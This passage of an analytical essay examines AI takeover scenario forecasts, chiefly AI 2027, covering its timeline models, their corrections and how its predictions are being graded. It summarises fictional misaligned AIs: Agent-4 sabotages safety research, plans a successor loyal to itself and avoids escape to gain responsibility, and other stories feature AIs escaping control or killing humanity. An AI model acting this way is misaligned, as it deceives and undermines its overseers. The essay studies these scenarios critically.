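The end of the Cold War does not seem to fully explain the loss of interest, because interest did not visibly return when the danger did. India and Pakistan enlarged their arsenals, North Korea built nuclear weapons, Russia invaded Ukraine and China began a large nuclear build-up. Yet when Scouras and colleagues finished their review, Congress had held no hearings on the new studies, and the reviewers had found no visible interest from any nuclear-armed government, including India's and Pakistan's.

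Defence officials had other priorities for much of this period, first terrorism and then the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of the new studies also described a war in South Asia, which American officials could not prevent by changing their own arsenal. The researchers again recommended abolishing nuclear weapons or cutting them drastically, proposals that governments had already rejected in the 1980s. Private groups and foundations worried about nuclear war paid for much of the research, so no federal agency had a programme of its own to defend.

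Scouras and colleagues suggest another reason for official silence. If the United States publicised the danger, its enemies might conclude that it was too afraid of the consequences to use its weapons, which would make its threats less credible. A government that took nuclear winter seriously might therefore say nothing about it. This explanation is hard to test, because a government that had lost interest would also say nothing.

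The clearest sign of renewed attention was the request for the National Academies review, which Scouras and colleagues thought reflected the concern of a few members of Congress rather than Congress as a whole.

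## How AI scenario forecasts are built

Like the TTAPS study, *AI 2027* rests on a chain of estimates, in this case from computer chips to superintelligence. It came with separate forecasts for most of the links, so other people could check them. Within five weeks, one reader's suggestions led to corrections that moved a central date by 18 months.

### The story and its two endings

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China steals its best model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By September a later model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are running.

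Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but outside a narrow range of questions it could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 sabotages some safety research and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. It does not try to escape, because it can expect people to give it more and more responsibility if it stays. Researchers notice warning signs, someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of managers and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

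The story splits here. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon advises most senior American officials. The United States and China both let AI run fast-growing zones of robot factories. They then agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, but it serves only the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

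Eli Lifland, one of the authors and a competitive forecaster, described the "slowdown" ending in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The company switches to a safer design, and its AI turns out to be aligned, although the developers have only a few months to check. The authors also tried to write a good ending with a much longer pause, but could not come up with international politics that seemed realistic to them. This reflects their pessimism about diplomacy, but it is not evidence that a longer pause is impossible.

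### The date came before the models

Lifland told AXRP that the story largely came before the models. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, with a timeline close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train it for those. He also thought that, if trends continued, AI would master every benchmark he knew of by about 2027.

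The team made its forecasts for computing power early and used them directly in the story. It made the forecasts for the superhuman coder and the takeoff later, when moving events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the text. These later forecasts affected the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland said they were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, valued these supplements more highly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he credited them with turning a cool story into a contribution backed by research. They did let readers check the reasoning, but a model built to explain a date its builders already believed is not independent evidence for that date. Errors in the model are also limited evidence against the date, because Kokotajlo's original reasons for it did not depend on the model.

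The authors gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024. By the time they published, they thought a close race was more likely, but they kept the lead because changing it would have affected the whole story. This simplification matters because with several equal companies, it would be harder for one company's AI to take over the government unnoticed.

### Computing power

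The forecasts of computing power have the best data behind them. AI 2027 extends existing trends in spending, chip production and efficiency. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train, and in the scenario the new data centres of OpenBrain, a fictional company, could train a model with 10²⁸, or 500 times as many. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI starts to speed up AI research and past trends stop being a good guide.

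However, the forecasters could not predict what an AI would be able to do from computing power alone, so they also needed a measure of ability.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) takes its main measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI systems programming tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. In early 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people 15 minutes, so its 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

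Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was ten years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. These central estimates differ by a factor of about 80, and no measurement could show which was better.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had tested human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to match the best humans on it in about 2026. They then estimated how many months of progress would separate such an AI from a superhuman coder, which must also handle huge codebases, work without automatic feedback and run far more cheaply. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the pace of progress in 2024, and Jurkovic's to about 33. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who gave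 estimates at the team's request, came to about 75.

Only the time horizon and cost estimates used much data. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that forecasters who list the gaps beyond a benchmark usually find more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of real work. The distinction is fair, but it too depends on judging in advance which skills matter, and the critic thought people did this badly.

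In all three sets of forecasts, 2027 was one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive. With adjustments for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy, the median forecasts were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### Why every doubling is over within 45 months

The dispute over the first method is mostly about its assumption of how fast the time horizon will grow. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take as long as the last, a 10% chance that doublings would slow down, and a 45% chance of "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

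If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then n doublings take

D + D(1 − r) + D(1 − r)² + … + D(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ = (D/r) × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it, so any number of doublings takes less than D/r months. With D = 4.5 and r = 0.1, that is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

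The table below applies the formula to three horizons in Lifland's range, starting from 15 minutes and counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

With accelerating growth, raising the required time horizon from ten years to 1,200 delays the superhuman coder by only four months. The starting level hardly matters either. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, AI would still have reached a ten-year horizon in 41 months instead of 37. At a constant pace, the lower start would have added more than two years. A forecast meant to be based on measurements of AI's abilities should depend on them more than this.

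The result depends heavily on D and r. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last rather than 10%, the limit moves from 45 months to 90, and a ten-year horizon takes 51 months to reach. METR's data give some idea of D, but Lifland told AXRP that the original 10% for r had simply seemed "roughly reasonable", and the first version of the model allowed for no uncertainty about it.

He had a better argument for some kind of acceleration. An AI that is better than people at everything should succeed on tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and growth at a constant pace never reaches infinity. He also thought that an AI able to finish a hundred-year project would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, because planning and correcting mistakes are much the same for both. This makes it plausible that the curve bends upwards at some point, but doesn't show when. When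 the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and get 2045, Lifland accepted that this was an unavoidable problem for now.

Even the accelerating curve reaches ten years of work only in about April 2028, about a year after OpenBrain has its superhuman coder in March 2027. The model can produce the earlier date only with a shorter required horizon, faster doublings or a large boost from AI that is already speeding up research.

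### titotal's critique and the corrections

The best-known attack on the timeline model is titotal's (2025) *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The pseudonymous computational physicist went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code and argued that its accelerating curve had neither a good theoretical basis nor support from past data. Another blogger, in *The practical value of flawed models*, called this curve the critique's main target. That blogger had already set the curve's probability to almost zero when experimenting with the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

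On his page with Jurkovic, Lifland addressed the oddity about starting levels by arguing that anyone who assumes a much weaker AI at the start should also give acceleration a lower probability, because the case for it is stronger at long horizons. This is reasonable, but the original code gave acceleration a fixed probability from the first day. In May 2025 he changed the code so that the probability rises as the horizon grows, which moved the first method's median back by five months.

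A more important error was the first model's assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would also double. The easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more effort. Correcting this added 13 months. Together with some smaller changes, the correction moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. A reader named Peter Johnson had prompted these corrections before titotal published. Titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

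The authors found another mistake in December 2025. They had meant to increase only the extra speed that AI adds to research, but the code increased the total. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the halfway figure should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

but the program calculated

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The model therefore had AI more than tripling the speed of research at a stage when it should have nearly doubled it. This error had moved the median about nine months too early. *AI 2027* also replaced its graph of the time horizon because the original curve had not come from the timeline model.

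Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which the team used to adjust the model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of work in general. Both sides have a good case. The model was much too fragile to support a date as exact as March 2027, and readers who took it for a measurement were misled. But the corrections of May 2025 did not move the forecast for superhuman coders into the distant future. The most likely year was still 2027 in the first method, and 2027 and 2028 were tied in the second.

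### From coder to superintelligence

The next part of the forecast had much less data behind it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and asked how soon superintelligence would follow if the company got no additional computing power for training. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up.

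| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up at start and end of step |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The three steps add up to 118 years of human research. They would take almost two years at the speed that applies when each step begins, or just over three months at the speed reached by the end of each step. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the speed rises gradually and the median is about a year, with superintelligence in April 2028. In the story it arrives four months earlier, in December 2027.

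The speed-ups come partly from surveys in which the team asked AI researchers hypothetical questions, such as how much better a company's top researcher is than its median one at choosing experiments. The team guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

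The evidence for the human-only times is much weaker. For the last step, the 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Lifland said it was hard even to know how to ask experts about these times, so the team relied on Kokotajlo's ideas and Lifland's own rough extensions of them. The TTAPS group could at least check its climate model against volcanic eruptions. The takeoff model had no similar test, because nobody has seen a company go from human-level to superhuman research.

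In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer to both forecasts, acknowledging that the forecasts depended substantially on intuitive judgement. They thought this was unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### The later model

At the end of 2025, the group replaced both forecasts with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point. Its first milestone is also easier to reach. The AI must be good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, but it doesn't have to supply 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed.

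The new model relates the time horizon to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms and data. In the model, progress slows if investment slows. Lifland now gives acceleration a 90% chance, but considers a wide range of strengths possible.

For the takeoff, the most important question is whether better AI improves AI research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Lifland explained this with two numbers. A tenfold improvement in software requires the total amount of research done so far to grow by a factor of 10^β. The same improvement makes AI better at choosing experiments, which multiplies the rate of research by 10^M. If S is the total research done so far, it grows at a rate proportional to

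S^(M/β)

If M is larger than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it reaches some physical limit. If M is 15% larger, for example, each doubling takes about 10% less time, the same pattern as in the disputed time-horizon curve. If M is 15% smaller, each takes about 11% longer, and there is no explosion. A modest error in M or β can therefore change whether the model predicts an explosion.

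The team estimates β from AI progress since the early 2010s. It estimates M by combining surveys about differences between researchers with data on how fast AI has moved from ordinary to top human level in other fields. This is better than guessing how many years humans would need on their own, but both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

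Since then the forecasts have moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly again and relied on new kinds of evidence, including how much AI speeds up its users and how fast AI companies' revenue is growing. The team had reason to look for other measures because AI was close to exhausting METR's set of tasks.

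Forecasters still rely on judgement, even with better models. In a post by the AI Futures Project, one of the forecasters guessed that the biggest reason his dates differed from Kokotajlo's, apart from the model's explicit settings, was how they each felt about recent progress in coding.

### Data, guesses and plot

| Part of the scenario | What the authors could measure | What they had to guess | What they chose for the story |
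|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Past spending and chip production | How long the trends last | One company far ahead |
| Superhuman coder | METR's time horizons | The horizon needed, and how sharply the curve bends | March 2027 |
| Faster AI research | Surveys of researchers | The size of each speed-up | |
| Takeoff | Very little | Decades of human-only research | Superintelligence in December 2027 |
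| The AI's goals | Experiments in which current models deceived people | Which goals training would produce | A drive for knowledge, growth and influence |
| Politics | About 25 role-playing exercises | How governments would react | The theft, the leak and the 6–4 vote |
| Extinction | Nothing comparable | Whether a misaligned AI would kill people | Biological weapons in mid-2030 |

The political and psychological parts have no model comparable to those for timelines and takeoff. The authors listed several possibilities for Agent-4's goals and chose one. Lifland recalled giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. He also said that the assumption of misalignment mostly reflected what the team already believed. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, and many of his co-authors put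 it close to 50%.

By these figures, the chance of those particular goals and human extinction occurring together would be no more than about 10%, even if everything else in the race ending came true. Readers who thought the authors expected exactly this ending misunderstood them. But the authors did think the race ending was more likely than the slowdown, and they believed humans could lose control in many other ways.

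### What a single scenario is for

Lifland said the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the largest questions, such as misalignment and the role of governments, he and his co-authors tried to choose what they thought most likely. They knew that many of the smaller details would be wrong.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have produced an unrealistic story. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the more likely outcome would never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 52%. The scenario therefore includes some deliberate surprises, and Lifland later thought it should have included more. This is a sound reason for including unlikely events, but readers cannot tell which events are forecasts and which only represent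 the general strangeness of the period.

The *AI 2027* website gives several reasons for writing such a detailed story. Working through a whole sequence of events reveals questions that people miss when they discuss the parts separately, as military planners find when they play out a war over Taiwan. Specific predictions also let others see later who was right. *AI 2027* calls the task strictly impossible, compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, and says in its preface that "much of this is guesswork". It asks people who disagree to write rival scenarios. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good ones, but Lifland was disappointed with the results.

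### Other ways to build a scenario

Some of the rival stories change the assumptions that matter most. According to Lifland, Steven Veld, who worked with the group, wrote one in which several companies have superhuman AI and a misaligned AI arranges for China to "steal" it. In another, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, an AI releases a deadly pathogen while it still needs people, and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. These stories show that the loss of control in the race ending does not depend on a single company or on years of waiting. They do not make that outcome more probable, because their writers started from similar beliefs about how AI would behave.

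Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a scenario for a different purpose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its middle chapters follow an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity. They did not expect events to follow this path and gave no dates. They argued that the ending is much easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the moves. An implausible detail in Sable's story therefore does little to weaken their case, which depends on the general argument that people cannot yet control what such an AI would want. The disadvantage is that events can hardly ever count against the story, whereas a reader can compare OpenBrain's progress with the calendar.

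In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman instead classify ways in which AI might lead to everyone's death, including some that nobody intends. Critch described one such mechanism in 2021, in which automated companies trade more and more with one another and competition drives them to use up resources that people need to survive. No AI has to plan a takeover for this to happen, so even a perfect test for treacherous AI would not prevent it. A list like this covers more dangers than a single story but does not show how likely each one is.

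In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND tested the sceptical claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They thought that even a war using all the world's nuclear weapons, and the nuclear winter that might follow, would probably leave survivors. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, and something would then have to kill the scattered survivors. Large quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases seemed more capable of making the whole planet uninhabitable.

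The RAND team concluded that human extinction would be extremely hard for an AI to bring about, but that they could not rule it out. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after people were gone. The race ending includes all four conditions, and its two years of robot building are there mainly to meet the last. RAND's result is therefore a useful check on the final step, extinction, but much less useful for checking the earlier ones. In the scenario, people have lost any realistic chance of controlling their future by the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies as a result.

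## How AI scenarios compare with events and other forecasts

*AI 2027* is easier to check than a forecast of nuclear winter because it gives months for its predictions, and many of those months have passed. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier written a scenario whose last chapter covers 2026.

### The 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story with a chapter for each year from 2022. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a blogger scored 35 predictions from the first three chapters, giving each 0 points if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. The blogger also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend supporting it).

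The yearly counts add up to 19 right predictions, 9 partly right or ambiguous ones and 7 wrong ones. The published totals differ slightly because of an adding error. The predictions were less accurate for later years, with 7 of 9 right for 2022 but only 7 of 16 for 2024. All the wrong ones were rated at least 3 for difficulty, so Kokotajlo had not missed anything obvious. However, the grading took only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed in places after comments from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

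Kokotajlo's technical predictions were more accurate than his social ones. Collier (2026) reviewed them with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, then train them to reason in steps and work as agents, and he got most of the years right. But he had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps by 2026, which he now thinks was probably wrong. New chip factories took longer than he had expected, and companies did not train their agents on games such as Diplomacy. Some predictions were too cautious. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and the real number is over a billion.

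Kokotajlo thinks this record should give his forecasts some credibility. But he cautioned Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 scenario and more changes in technology, including new AI designs and AI that takes over AI research. The 2021 scenario is therefore good evidence that he can predict the next steps for an existing technology, but weaker evidence that he can predict what happens after AI starts to improve itself.

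### Grading *AI 2027*

An early check put events about one month behind the scenario. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a blogger found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, but acknowledged that these were the easiest to check. The scenario had come out four months before August, so events had taken five months to cover four months of the story, or 80% of the predicted speed.

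Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, applied the same idea more fully in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in about October, so two months of predicted growth took six months, a pace of about a third.

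| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June | About October |
| Lead over the next American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| METR's 80% time horizon | | 1.04 of the pace in the authors' model, 0.66 of the pace in their published graph |

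Progress on the time horizon was on schedule by the corrected curve, and a third too slow by the one that readers first saw.

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they did not want those to dominate the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their choice is sensible, and it made their own forecast look worse. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

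The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The score is therefore a poor measure of how fast this help was growing.

In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%. Some of this increase may come from a change in method, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one on SWE-bench. The team also recorded errors that can't be measured as a pace. In the scenario, China combines its AI companies in a national project in mid-2026, and the leading American company can keep out professional criminals and disloyal employees. Neither seemed to have happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

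People outside the team have been somewhat more generous. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) describes an independent tracker that follows 53 predictions. In April, it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as only "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate is 51% for all the predictions, 61% for the testable ones, or 87% if the emerging ones are also left out, so it depends heavily on how unclear cases are counted.

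AI became good at hacking sooner than the scenario predicted, and good at some other things later. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI reached that level. To the tracker's creator, risks seemed to be arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, but finding such flaws is itself a capability.

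FutureSearch, the forecasting company that contributed the most cautious dates to *AI 2027*, was also struck by the parallels. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters compared the scenario's account of Pentagon contracts with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025, more than a year ahead of the story. In one of the looser comparisons, the scenario's officials sideline individual employees who care about safety, whereas the real government blacklisted a whole company. The forecaster admitted that it is hard to measure how well a story matches events, and moved the date for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

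Like *AI 2027*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that also expected human-level AI by 2027 has a mixed record. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a blogger graded the essay's main predictions: three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fall far behind, was clearly wrong. The blogger also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to skew the grading later.

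### How the expected dates moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the dates by which Lifland and Kokotajlo had forecast a 50% chance of AI matching top human experts at nearly every mental task. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the team announced in April.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
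|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast of the end of humanity. They exaggerated the change by comparing his old most likely year, 2027, with new median dates. His median had moved by between two and three years. The larger change came before publication, when Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier over about four years. Anyone who reads the delays of 2025 as a retreat by the forecasters would also need to explain that earlier shift.

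The dates moved later in 2025 because progress was somewhat slower than expected and because of corrections to the model. Lifland also cited a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for the dates moving earlier in 2026. METR's newer data showed the time horizon doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years of work to one. At a doubling every four months, this lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. His change of judgement therefore accounts for around a third of his shift, and the rest came mostly from measurements of AI capability.

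In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028. But estimates of the present speed-up differ widely. The date would be September 2027 with the fourfold figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and May 2029 with the 1.2 at the top of the range METR measured.

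The new method, the time-horizon method and a third based on revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Their forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it makes the dates harder to score, because a late arrival will not count against the forecasts if governments slow development.

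### The scenario's late 2026 and the real one

By the end of 2026 in the scenario, the leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion and is worth $2.5 trillion. AI nearly doubles the speed of the company's research on algorithms. In January 2027 its newest model is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and triples the speed of that research.

One reviewer's doubts about the revenue forecast in *AI 2027* now look mistaken. In 2025 Inference Magazine's review called the basis for the scenario's forecast of $100 billion in 2027 very flimsy, and pointed out that OpenAI itself did not expect to pass that level until 2029. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for the quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion.

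General ability has also risen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. In August, the AI Futures Project's model had the score starting at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, so it would not have reached 174 until mid-2027. The project admitted that its input data were rough, so part of the gap may be due to a starting point that was too low.

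Evidence about AI research itself is less favourable to the scenario. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. This is rapid improvement, but an AI nearly as good as the best research engineers should not fail at half of such tasks. The result also falls short of a more cautious forecast. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejected Anthropic's date in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* but still expected AI to usually succeed at full-day research engineering tasks by then. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, and early 2027 is still a few months away.

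Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if research problems are getting harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it included figures.

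These results fit the other main objection in Inference Magazine's review, which has held up much better than the one about revenue. The reviewer argued that AI companies lack computing power for experiments far more than they lack programmers. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at perhaps ten or twelve sizes, and each test can take days or weeks. A superhuman coder would therefore make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, whereas *AI 2027* assumes 5 times. Nobody has a superhuman coder yet, so the higher figure could still be right. But DeepMind's experience shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a clear jump in its research speed.

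In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the scenario, whose chapters on 2026 are about coding, hacking and jobs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. OpenAI alone published solutions or progress on 372 problems in October. Lifland and his colleagues had expected AI to become superhuman at coding first and at other intellectual work later, but that order now looks less certain.

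### What other forecasters expect

Most forecasters of 2025 made the same kind of mistake as *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people overestimated that year's test scores and underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but it reached 81%. AI companies earned about twice the revenue they had forecast.

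The largest comparison of expert views on catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the table are specialists in the risk being forecast.

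| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the experts thought an AI catastrophe more likely. Both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the groups, which puzzled Karger and colleagues because the participants had good reasons to listen to one another. Selection may explain some of the gap, since people who become experts on AI risk are often those who already worry about it.

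The institute later scored the questions that had come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear link to how much risk they saw. The AI results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' slow timelines, but much weaker evidence on whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

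Forecasters still disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind, largely because of the results in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

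Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), question how much anyone should infer from AI's performance in mathematics. They expect rapid progress but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so an AI can practise on millions of them, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research plan was wise. They also expect people and organisations, more than the technology, to set the pace of change.

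OpenAI's figures give this view some support, because its agents' success varied so much from task to task. But the agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though programmers can usually test such code. Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research therefore seems plausible for some parts of that research but premature for the whole.

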